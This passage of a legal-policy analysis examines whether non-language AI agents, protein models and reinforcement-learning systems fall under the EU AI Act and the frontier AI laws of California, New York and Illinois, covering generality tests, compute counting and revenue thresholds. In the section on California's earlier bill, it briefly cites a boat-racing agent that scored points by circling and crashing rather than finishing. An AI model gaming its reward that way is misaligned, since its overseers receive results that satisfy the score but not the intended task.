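| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | 4.5 |

Eight of the 15 models reach a threshold of 3.5, four reach 4.0 and only o1 reaches 4.5. These counts are the same whichever average is used. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well and name GPT-4o as a model it would include, although GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their results. They recommend that the authorities regularly review whichever threshold they choose.

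A threshold of 4.0 would also be hard to reconcile with the Act. It would exclude Llama 3.1, whose 405 billion parameters are hundreds of times the figure in recital 98, but include a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. This supports the Commission's view that size and compute are imperfect proxies for ability, but a strict capability test could also exclude language models that should count under the recital.

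### Testing an agent that cannot speak

Under the framework, tests must suit the kinds of input and output a model was built for. Burden and colleagues include sensorimotor signals in their list of modalities, and a model that shows competence in a domain through one modality counts as competent in that domain. An agent that only moves things would therefore not have to produce text to show that it can reason.

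However, it would have to accept instructions. The protocol excludes any model that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks, such as an agent that pursues one fixed goal, on the grounds that people could not put such a model to a wide variety of uses. Instructions can be spoken or given as a few demonstrations, so an agent that could watch a worker pack an unfamiliar kind of parcel and then do the same would continue to the tests.

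Someone would have to invent most of those tests. ADeLe includes questions from law-school admission tests and civil service exams, which can't be used to test an agent without language. The new tests would need physical or simulated tasks, with rubrics and difficulty ratings. To test attention and search, the agent might have to find a mislabeled box among thousands. To test learning, it could work out how a new machine operates after a few demonstrations, and to test quantitative reasoning, it could load trucks within weight limits.

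Comprehension and expression would be the hardest domain to test fairly. The framework's definition allows for "other semantic representations" besides natural language, so reading a floor plan might count as comprehension. Expressing an idea through movement alone is much more difficult. Burden and colleagues recognize that some outputs are too limited for a model to show competence, in the extreme case a single yes-or-no bit. An agent's movements carry far more information than that, but assessors might still struggle to tell whether it lacked ideas or just the means to express them.

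The choice of average made no difference for the language models, but it could then decide the outcome for the agent. Suppose the agent scores 5 in three domains and 1 in comprehension and expression. Its arithmetic mean is 4.0, its geometric mean about 3.3 and its harmonic mean 2.5. With a threshold of 3.5, it is general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean. It would also qualify under a rule that required it to reach the threshold in only three of the four domains.

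Burden and colleagues consider the arithmetic mean reasonable because it is simple and gives nearly the same results as the alternatives for current models. They also suggest that a three-out-of-four rule could allow for the occasional blind spot. Both choices would make it easier for a silent agent to count as general, but the evidence for them comes entirely from language models, whose scores are fairly even across the domains. A regulator that expects to assess very uneven systems would need to decide whether a severe weakness in language should count against generality.

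It would also have to decide what equipment the agent could use during the test. Burden and colleagues note that even a language model can do nothing for a user who has no interface for instructing it, and they want assessors to specify any added components in advance and use the same ones for every model. The agent might pass the instruction requirement if the permitted equipment included software that turned spoken requests into goals for it, but without that software it could be excluded before the tests began.

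## The three-part test in California, New York and Illinois

The three American states with frontier AI laws put their test of generality in the statute itself. Under California's SB 53, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, a foundation model is an AI model that is "all of the following":

- "Trained on a broad data set."
- "Designed for generality of output."
- "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks."

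New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the definitions section of the RAISE Act, has the same three conditions, and so does the Illinois act. Only a foundation model can be a frontier model, so a model that fails any of the conditions falls outside the frontier rules, however much compute its developer used. In a lawsuit, the state would normally have to prove that the model meets all three, so the developer would need to defeat the state's case on only one.

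The conditions do not mention text, neural networks or self-supervision, so they don't exclude the simulated agent described earlier just because it never learned from text. The term "artificial intelligence model" is also broad. In California and New York it means an engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments", which clearly include a robot's motor commands. This definition does not require learning, but the first of the three conditions does, so a program made only of hand-written rules doesn't qualify.

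Other parts of the acts show that legislators had language models in mind. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report that lists the languages the model supports and its "modalities of output". The developer of an agent that does not use language could state that it supports no languages and produces only movements. That would be unusual, but the acts do not make language support a condition of coverage.

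### Breadth of the training data

The acts require broad training data but don't specify what kind of breadth counts. A data set could be broad because it covers many subjects, comes from many sources, mixes several types of data or is very large. A language model trained on much of the web qualifies on most of these readings. The choice of reading matters much more for a model trained on every protein sequence that biologists have recorded. Its developer could argue that the data are narrow because they contain only proteins, while the state could reply that they cover organisms from bacteria to whales.

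Size alone probably does not make a data set "broad". The compute threshold already selects for large training runs, so the word would add little if it only meant "big".

The best evidence of what California's legislators understood by the term is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that staff prepared for a hearing shortly before the bill passed. It describes foundation models as tools pre-trained on extensive data sets "covering a wide range of knowledge and skills", which suggests breadth of subject matter and would probably exclude the protein model. California courts can consult such analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but this one is inconclusive because it also contrasts generative AI, trained on massive data sets, with predictive AI, trained on small and specific ones. The protein model's data are both massive and specific,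 so it fits neither description.

A developer that trained its model in stages has a weaker argument that the model doesn't meet this condition. The condition requires training on a broad data set, but it doesn't require all the training data to be broad. If a company takes a model trained on web data and then trains it for months on recordings of one type of robot arm, the finished model has still been trained on broad data.

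The developer of the simulated agent could make the more basic argument that experience an agent generates by acting is not a "data set".

### The developer's design

The design condition depends on what the developer intended to build, whereas the EU definition applies to a model that "displays" significant generality, whatever its developer intended. The two tests can therefore give different results when a model turns out to be more capable than planned. For example, a company might build a model to manage warehouses and then discover that it can also run a chemistry laboratory and repair software. Those extra abilities count under the EU definition, but in the three states the company could argue that it designed the model for warehouses and did not intend the rest.

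This result is awkward because unplanned abilities were a large part of what worried legislators. In the entry on SB 53 in Cavello, Garcia and Tursman's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions of AI, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology explains that the definition responded to models that could perform many tasks without anyone having designed or trained them specifically to do so. To make sense, "designed" must therefore require only that the developer wanted a model with general uses, not that it planned each task.

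Courts would probably check a developer's account of its intentions against other evidence, such as design documents, tests run during development, advertising, statements to investors and the training itself. A company that trained its agent in thousands of different simulated environments, for example, would struggle to explain why an agent meant only to manage a warehouse needed them. The simulated agent would probably satisfy this condition, since its developer set out to build a general agent. The accident argument is more promising for a company that aimed at one job and ended up with a more general system than it expected.

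The phrase "generality of output" is also ambiguous. It could mean several kinds of output, such as text, pictures and sound, or varied content within one kind. The first reading would exclude a model that produces only text, which is implausible for a law written with language models in view. If varied content within one kind is enough, movement might qualify too, since a robot can use the same set of motor commands to pack a box, pour a liquid or open a door. A language model's generality comes from the ways it can combine a fixed set of tokens, which weakens the objection a developer might raise that its robot only chooses from a small, fixed set of joint movements.

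### How adaptable a model must be

The adaptability condition concerns what a trained model could do with further work. In one respect it is easier to meet than its EU counterpart, which requires a model to be capable of "competently performing" a wide range of tasks. The state definition does not require competence. A model that does only one task when released could still qualify if a little fine-tuning would enable it to do many others.

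The acts set no limit on how much further work counts as adaptation. With enough retraining, almost any large neural network could learn almost any task, but at some point the developer has in effect built a new model. If the simulated agent can learn to use an unfamiliar machine from fifty demonstrations in an afternoon, it is adaptable in any ordinary sense. Its developer has a good argument that it is not adaptable if each new machine takes six months and most of the original compute. A court would have to decide cases between these extremes.

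A developer might also argue that nobody can adapt its model because it sells only a sealed product. This argument is weaker because "adaptable" describes the model, not what customers are allowed to do with it. The EU definition expressly applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market, but the state definition has no such wording.

Tasks are also hard to count. Packing boxes and packing crates could be one task or two, and the acts contain no list of tasks. The word "distinctive" doesn't help, because it normally means characteristic or unusual, and the legislators almost certainly meant "distinct". Bogen describes all three conditions as under-defined and expects disputes over them.

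Each condition also requires different evidence: records of the training data, proof of the developer's plans, and tests of the model. The developer holds most of this evidence, so a state official who suspected that an unreported system was a foundation model could have as much trouble getting it as the AI Office in Brussels.

### Where the wording came from

Bogen traces the state definition to the Stanford paper that coined the term "foundation model", and adds that the deliberations over the EU AI Act probably influenced the wording on generality. A comparison of the texts supports this and suggests that the source was the negotiating position on the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That position defined a foundation model as one that is "trained on broad data at scale", is "designed for generality of output", and "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

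The Stanford definition had no design condition and referred to "downstream" tasks. The Parliament's text and SB 53 both contain the phrase "designed for generality of output" and the unusual word "distinctive". The match is too close to be a coincidence, although California's drafters may have taken the words from another bill that had already borrowed them. Their main change was to replace "broad data at scale" with "a broad data set". SB 53 covers scale through its compute threshold instead.

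The EU dropped the Parliament's wording, which tested the developer's intention, in the negotiations of late 2023. California later adopted such a test. The state definition does not mention self-supervision, so developers of systems that are not language models cannot misread it as a requirement. But those systems must meet firm conditions on data and design that the final EU definition lacks.

### California's earlier bill

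SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It did not require a model to be general-purpose, so it would have covered a protein model above both thresholds on the same terms as a language model.

Newsom's veto message criticized the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous or more so. SB 53, the law that replaced it, moved further away from covering specialized models by adding a requirement that the model be a foundation model. It kept the same compute threshold and dropped the cost condition from the definition.

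The committee analysis doesn't explain this addition. It uses "frontier models" and "general purpose AI" as two names for the same thing and gives four examples, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, all of them language models. The committee may have regarded the three conditions as describing frontier models rather than restricting them. The bill's history supports this reading. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 also covered some foundation models below the compute threshold, which legislators removed to meet objections from opponents. In that earlier version, the term "foundation model" helped set the bill's outer limit. Every covered model had to meet both the definition of a foundation model and the compute threshold only after that change.

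The sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, wanted to keep the class small so that the law would regulate "a small number of well-resourced companies" and only their most advanced models, as Bogen quotes him. That aim explains the high compute threshold, but not why a specialized model above the threshold, from an equally rich company, should be exempt.

Two of the dangers that the committee analysis describes came from systems that were not general-purpose. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it favored toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The other system learned to play a boat-racing game and scored more points by driving in circles and crashing than by finishing the race. Both systems were much too small for either California bill to cover. SB 1047 would have covered a similar drug-design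 system built with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, but SB 53 probably would not.

### What New York's amendment removed

New York's original RAISE Act, a 2025 State Senate bill, had the same compute and cost thresholds as SB 1047 and also had no generality condition. It also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Its broad definition of an AI model included any part of an information system that used "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs.

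The drafters do not seem to have thought much about the difference between frontier models and foundation models. New York's *A. 6453*, the companion bill as introduced in the Assembly, required developers to test whether a frontier model could help to create "another foundation model", but never defined that term. The Senate version uses "another frontier model" instead. The drafters apparently thought of every frontier model as a foundation model, but their definition did not require it to be one.

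The amendment of March 2026 did. The table compares how the two versions treat several models. The first four exceed both original thresholds.

| Model | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | Covered | Covered |
| Model trained only on protein sequences | Covered | Probably not covered, because its data are not broad |
| Model designed only to transcribe speech | Covered | Not covered, because its developer did not design it for general output |
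| General agent trained only in simulation | Covered | Unclear, because it may not have a broad data set |
| General language model above 10^26 operations that cost less than $100 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Small model distilled from a covered model | Could be covered | Covered only if it meets the new definition itself |

SB 1047 would have treated the first five models as the original New York act did. The amendment removed the only way the act could cover a narrow model.

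There is no sign that anyone in New York decided that narrow systems above the threshold were safe. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or else veto it. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's wording and kept some of New York's own provisions. The findings in the New York State Senate's amending bill give no reason for the new condition. They mention foundation models only as a source of benefits and, like California's findings, attribute the danger to advanced AI systems in general.

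Commentators paid little attention to the change. MultiState notes that the final act leaves out distilled models, and concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, also says the amendment removed the cost condition and distilled models. Neither discusses the effect of requiring a foundation model.

That effect was easy to miss at the time. Maldonado dates the first model above 10^26 operations, the language model Grok 3, to February 2025, four months before New York's legislature passed the original bill. All or nearly all the models above the threshold then would have been general language models. The most likely explanation for the amendment is that the governor wanted New York's law to match California's and nobody had reason to notice the lost coverage.

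This history could still matter in court. Judges usually assume that legislators who change a statute's wording mean to change its effect. A company with a large protein model could point out that New York's earlier definition covered its model and that the new one adds three conditions. The state could answer that the legislature was copying California's law as a whole, but the added conditions would still be in the statute. The history gives a New York developer of narrow systems a slightly stronger argument than a California developer has, because California's wider definition was in a separate bill that never became law.

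### Illinois and the proposals in Congress

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as closely following those of California and New York. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the three conditions word for word.

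The Illinois text defines "artificial intelligence" but not "artificial intelligence model". It takes its definition from the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act and adds that the term includes generative AI, which does not limit it to generative systems. A lawyer arguing that a robot's control network is an AI model can quote the words about physical environments directly from the California and New York acts, but in Illinois would have to start from the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act.

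The public also loses more in Illinois when a model fails the three-part test, because large frontier developers there must pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. A company whose only large model fell outside the definition would avoid the audit and the other duties. Illinois and California both encourage frontier developers to report serious incidents with foundation models below the compute threshold, but neither extends this to systems that are not foundation models, so the company would not be asked to report accidents even voluntarily.

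The same definition may reach federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists "foundation model" and "frontier model" among the terms the draft defines. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft's definition of a frontier model largely agrees with those of the states and covers foundation models above 10^26 operations. Maldonado describes it as matching California's. This fits the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, which presents the draft as a way to turn leading state laws into national standards.

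The draft also differs from the state laws in other ways. Even an ordinary frontier developer would need revenue above $50 million to be covered. A catastrophic risk would not have to involve a single incident, and developers would have to report some safety incidents that caused no actual harm. None of these differences would help extend coverage to systems that are not foundation models.

Another provision of the draft could make the gap harder to close by stopping states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. If Congress adopted the draft with the states' definition, New York could not return to its original, wider definition during that time. States might also be unable to enforce a rule requiring the developer of a very large protein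 model to publish a safety framework. They could still regulate how companies use a finished system, so a rule about robots in warehouses would probably survive.

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill draws on the earlier draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte said it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", and Wiener had said much the same of SB 53. Neither federal proposal has become law.

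## Compute, market and revenue conditions that apply to any architecture

The developer of a system general enough to meet one of these definitions may still have no duties under these laws. The EU's upper tier and all the state frontier rules depend on training compute, the EU's model rules apply only once a model is on the market, and the heaviest state duties apply only to companies with high revenue. None of these conditions depends on whether the system is a language model, but the rules for counting compute are hard to apply to an agent that learns from its own actions.

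### What counts as training compute in the EU

The European Commission counts compute in two ways. For its rule of thumb of 10^23 FLOP, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk refers to "cumulative" compute, which is broader. As a general rule, providers should then include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. An annex to the guidelines gives examples:

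| Use of compute | Does it count toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating unpublished synthetic data for training | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model that the new model learns to imitate | No |
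| Training auxiliary models, such as value functions and reward models | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

Synthetic data is data that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

Excluding auxiliary models matters most for reinforcement learning. A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current situation, so that training can favor actions that turned out better than expected. A reward model scores the agent's behavior when no simple rule can do so. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists reward models among the uses of compute that matter for performance but that existing metrics miss. If an agent's value function were a separate network as large as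 the agent, training it could take about as much compute as training the agent, and none of that compute would count.

Many developers instead build the agent and its value function as one network with shared parameters. The annex is confusing about this case. It excludes the training of an auxiliary model even where that model "coincides with" the model in question, but it also requires providers to include any compute that directly updates the model's parameters. Training a shared network fits both descriptions. *Measuring Training Compute*, which sets out recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would be easier to apply here because it treats parts that a developer has trained together as a single model.

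Excluding exploratory work could also leave out a large amount of compute. Final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research and development compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A laboratory still looking for a workable alternative to language models might spend an even larger share on experiments it never has to count.

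### A worked example

Suppose the simulated agent is a network with 20 billion parameters. It takes 2 × 10^13 steps in its environments, where each step is one observation followed by one action. The developer records every step and trains the network on it four times.

Running a network once takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the result takes about four more, which explains the 6 in the formula for language models given earlier. The agent's training therefore costs roughly:

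- Learning: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) × 4 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- Acting: 2 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The agent's learning alone takes just under 10^25 FLOP, but including acting brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The developer would then have to notify the Commission, and the law would presume that the agent, if it is a general-purpose AI model, has capabilities matching the most advanced models. Whether acting counts doesn't matter for the lower threshold of 10^23, because learning alone uses 96 times that amount.

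The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. Leaving out the acting changes the total by nearly 8%, well within that margin. The margin exists because precise estimates are difficult, and it doesn't clearly allow a developer to leave out a whole category of compute. But the Commission would find it hard to fault a developer that reported 9.6 × 10^24 and documented its assumptions. The AI Office's stricter April 2025 draft accepted only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, a limit this omission would have exceeded.

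The method of estimation could also affect the answer. Providers may estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. By the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips running at half their peak speed would need about 22 days for the learning alone and 24 days for the learning and acting together. A developer that used the same chips for both would automatically include the acting unless it separated the two.

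### Whether acting counts as training

The guidelines do not mention the experience an agent gathers by acting. The best argument for counting the compute used to gather it is an analogy with synthetic data. If a language model writes practice problems for its own later training, and the developer keeps them private, the compute used to write them counts. Similarly, the agent runs its network to produce private data that it later learns from. This analogy is an inference from the annex, not a position the Commission has taken. The general rule supports the same conclusion, because the agent would have nothing to learn from without acting. The AI Office's draft also supports it, since it covered activities "directly feeding into" training.

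The compute used for acting probably counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A developer could object that acting does not adjust any parameters. That is a good argument under the narrower count for 10^23 FLOP, but a weak one for 10^25, because generating synthetic data counts there and doesn't adjust parameters either. A more serious objection is that the simulator supplies much of the experience, so the data aren't synthetic in the usual sense, but the network still had to run at every step.

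The Commission may have to settle the question even if nobody builds a general agent without language. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning on answers the models generate, and the compute used to generate those answers raises the same question.

Acting can also use much more compute than it does in this example. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the agent's experience, the agent must take ten times as many steps to supply the same amount of training data. Acting then uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total rises to 1.76 × 10^25, which is beyond what the 30% margin can cover. If the agent instead runs its network 50 times to compare possible moves before each action, acting uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, over four times as much as learning. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, that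 self-play, in which a system practices against itself, relies heavily on this sort of computation.

A developer might be able to avoid the threshold by publishing the agent's recorded experience and arguing that, under the exclusion for public data, the compute used to generate it no longer counts. The Commission's reason for the exclusion is that synthetic data on the open web may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that generated the data itself and knows how much compute it used, but the exclusion's wording doesn't rule out the argument.

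It is also unclear whether the simulator's operations count. The general rule seems to include them because they contribute to the agent's capabilities, but the synthetic-data rule refers only to "forward passes", or runs of a model. If drawing a realistic scene took a trillion operations per step, the simulator would use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice as much as the agent.

Developers can also save compute by reusing older agents. In kickstarting, a new agent starts by imitating an existing one while also learning from its own rewards. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that this and similar techniques could cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, and found the AI Act unclear on how to treat them. The guidelines, published five months later, partly resolve this. If a developer copies the older agent's parameters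 into the new one, the older agent's training compute counts towards the new agent's total. If the new agent only imitates the older one, that compute probably doesn't count, because the annex excludes parent models in distillation.

Even above 10^25 FLOP, the agent's provider could contest the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission will consider benchmark results and how far the model exceeds the threshold. An agent at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP that can't answer a written question would do badly in most comparisons with leading language models. It might still be better than all of them at running a warehouse, and the guidelines do not specify which capabilities should decide the outcome. The provider's duties would continue while the Commission considered the challenge.

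### Models without a pre-training run

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that nearly every major frontier AI law is written on the assumption that new capabilities come mainly from larger pre-training runs. Pre-training is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The AI Office stated this assumption in its draft, writing that pre-training accounted for the vast majority of training compute "within the current paradigm". It also warned that its focus on pre-training was especially likely to change.

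The final guidelines kept part of that focus. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the "large pre-training run", which it describes as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities. It treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Providers must estimate their total compute before this run begins, and if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate risks throughout the lifecycle.

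The simulated agent gains its general abilities in one long run of reinforcement learning, with no separate pre-training stage. A regulator could reasonably treat that run as the foundational one, and the developer would know the run's compute budget in advance, as a language model developer does.

An agent that never stops learning is harder to fit into this scheme. Its developer might start with a few simple tasks and add new ones for years, with no single training run that is clearly foundational. The developer would then have no obvious date by which to estimate total compute. The Commission expects providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, so the agent could exceed 10^25 FLOP long after its release. However, recital 111 of the Act describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". A developer could cite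 those words to exclude the compute the agent used to learn in customers' warehouses.

Compute that a released agent uses to plan, without learning, does not count in either case. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the Act disregards compute used to run a finished model. An agent that plans for an hour before each decision could therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its training compute.

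Under the guidelines, a customer that retrains the agent generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. That means at least 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly seven trillion further steps at the same rate of learning. A forklift manufacturer adapting the agent to its own machines would be very unlikely to need that many steps.

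### The state rule

The state laws set a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and their counting rule is much shorter. In California, the total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The act mentions reinforcement learning only as a later stage, but the simulated agent's reinforcement learning still counts because it was the original training run.

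The agent in the worked example used about a tenth of the compute needed to reach the state threshold. With ten times as many steps, learning would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations and acting 8 × 10^24, so whether acting counts would again determine whether the agent reached the threshold. The case for counting it is stronger here than in the EU, because the act covers the computing power used to train the model, and acting is part of the training run. The same reasoning would include the compute used for a value function and perhaps for the simulator, since the act lists no exclusions.

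The reference to a preceding foundation model creates a different uncertainty. Suppose a developer trains an agent only to sort parcels and later extends it into a general agent. The parcel sorter wasn't a foundation model, so the developer might argue that the compute used to train it falls outside the rule. That argument is weak if the work was continuous, because the early training looks like the first part of the original run.

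The state laws also count integer operations, so they include computation on chips that use whole-number arithmetic, but they do not specify how to count spikes or analogue computation.

### Placing a model on the EU market

The EU's duties for model providers start when a provider places the model on the Union market, which means first supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The provider can supply the model through online access, a download or a physical copy. The European Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A logistics company that never sold its agent but used it to fill customers' orders in Rotterdam would be covered.

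A developer outside the EU can be covered through its customers. If it sells the agent to an American forklift manufacturer, which then sells the forklifts in Germany, the developer normally counts as the agent's provider. The manufacturer becomes the provider instead if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where customers may distribute or use the agent.

The research exception in Article 3(63) probably covers much of the current work on alternatives to language models, however much compute it uses. But the duty to notify the European Commission can begin before training ends, when the model isn't yet on the market. The most sensible way to reconcile the two is to look at the developer's plans, since the Commission expects notification from companies that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. A laboratory with no such plans would have nothing to report,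 although it would have to reconsider if it later decided to sell the model.

Recital 97 exempts models that a company uses only for minor internal purposes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital can't remove the Act's market requirement, but a company that runs a very capable agent internally could not safely rely on the exemption.

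Laboratories often publish their models, and doing so can reduce their legal duties. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to supply technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A license that allows only research use does not qualify as open-source. For an agent that learned entirely from its own simulated experience, the copyright policy might have little to cover.

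### Training and revenue in the state laws

In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, provided it has used or intends to use enough compute. It does not have to sell anything, and the law has no general exception for research.

From that point, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. According to the law firm Goodwin, those employees can sue. The transparency report is due later, when the developer deploys the model by making it available to a third party. A company that used the agent only in its own warehouses would not have to publish that report in California, although the same use could place the agent on the EU market.

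Only large frontier developers need a safety framework and, in California, must send the state summaries of internal risk every three months. They must also summarize their risk assessments in the transparency report. The $500 million revenue threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, which takes effect in January 2027, divides the framework and transparency report requirements between large and other frontier developers in the same way.

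Money from investors does not count as revenue. Yann LeCun started his world-model company too late in 2025 for it to have significant revenue that year, so it could not be a large frontier developer in 2026 unless a large company controlled it. A minority investment from a large company would not make the two companies affiliates. Ineffable Intelligence, the reinforcement-learning company that David Silver founded after leaving Google DeepMind, is about as young, so the same applies to it.

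Such companies could still afford to exceed the compute thresholds. At the speed the Commission assumes for an H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour cost $2, the run would cost about $110 million, which a well-funded startup could pay before selling anything. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $11 million.

The revenue test includes affiliates, so a lab owned by a large technology company can meet it through its parent. Google DeepMind develops world models and robot models as well as Gemini, and its parent company, Alphabet, has annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta and Nvidia also exceed the threshold many times over. If any of these companies trained a covered agent with more than 10^26 operations, that company would be subject to all the state duties.

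The table assumes that the agent already meets the definition of a general-purpose AI model and of a foundation model.

| Developer and agent | Duties in the EU | Duties in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Startup; 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP; research only | None | None |
| Same agent, on sale in the EU | Basic duties; probably also those for systemic risk, if acting counts | None |
| Startup; above 10^26 operations; research only | None, unless it plans to sell the agent | Incident reports and truthful statements; protection for whistleblowers in California |
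| Same agent, on sale in all three places | Basic duties and, presumably, those for systemic risk | The same, plus a transparency report |
| Company with revenue above $500 million; above 10^26 operations; on sale in all three places | Basic duties and, presumably, those for systemic risk | The same, plus a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

The EU has no revenue threshold, so a startup that sells a very capable agent there might have to evaluate it and mitigate its risks as Google would. Even a company with no sales could face a fine of €15 million.

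## Reinforcement-learning agents

None of these definitions covers a narrow reinforcement-learning agent, such as one that only plays chess. A language model remains covered however much reinforcement learning its developer adds. A general agent that never learned from text, like the simulated agent described earlier, probably meets the EU definition. Its status in California, New York and Illinois depends mainly on whether the agent's own experience counts as "a broad data set".

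The table takes the conditions one at a time. It assumes that each system has used enough compute to pass the relevant threshold.

| Condition | Narrow game player | Language model with heavy reinforcement learning | General agent trained without language |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: significant generality | No, because it has one kind of skill | Yes, because training on text gave it general abilities | Yes, if tests confirm it |
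| EU: competent at a wide range of distinct tasks | No, because playing games is a narrow set of tasks | Yes | Yes, if its jobs differ as much as laboratory work and warehouse management |
| EU: other developers can build it into various products | Doubtful, because few products outside gaming could use it | Yes | Yes, in robots, vehicles and software |
| Commission's rule of thumb | Fails, because it produces no language | Passes | Fails if it only acts, but its abilities can override the result |
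| States: broad data set | No, because its data come from one game or a few | Yes, because it learned from web text | Disputed, but probably yes if the developer stores the experience |
| States: designed for generality of output | No, because its developer wanted it to win games | Yes | Probably, because its developer wanted a general agent |
| States: adaptable to a wide range of tasks | Probably not without training it again | Yes | Probably, if it learns new jobs quickly |
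| Overall | Outside all the definitions | Inside all of them | Probably inside the EU definition, uncertain in the states |

### Game players and other narrow agents

The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP "specifically for playing chess or video games". That is ten times the compute threshold in its rule of thumb, but the Commission places the model out of scope. The model fails the rule of thumb because it can't generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. If it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, that confirms that it is not a general-purpose AI model.

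The chess-playing model in the Commission's example is narrow and does not produce language, but only the narrowness has a basis in Article 3(63). The Commission also words the point about narrowness as a condition ("if"), so a game-playing model with many other abilities could still qualify as general-purpose. A company with a general agent could not rely on the chess example merely because its agent does not produce language.

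Most of the famous successes of reinforcement learning are narrow in this sense. Those that Silver and Sutton list in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) include backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II, solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand and cooling data centers. They acknowledge that these agents did not move from simulation, where each problem has one precise reward, to open-ended real-world problems. Much of the progress in reinforcement learning with neural networks is still confined to single tasks, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026).

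### Language models with heavy reinforcement learning

Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train their language models, but this doesn't take the models outside the EU definition. The European Commission's guidelines count a provider's later development of a model, including "fine-tuning for specialisation", as part of the same model, and they set no limit on later training. If a developer used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the result would still be the same model, and it would still generate language.

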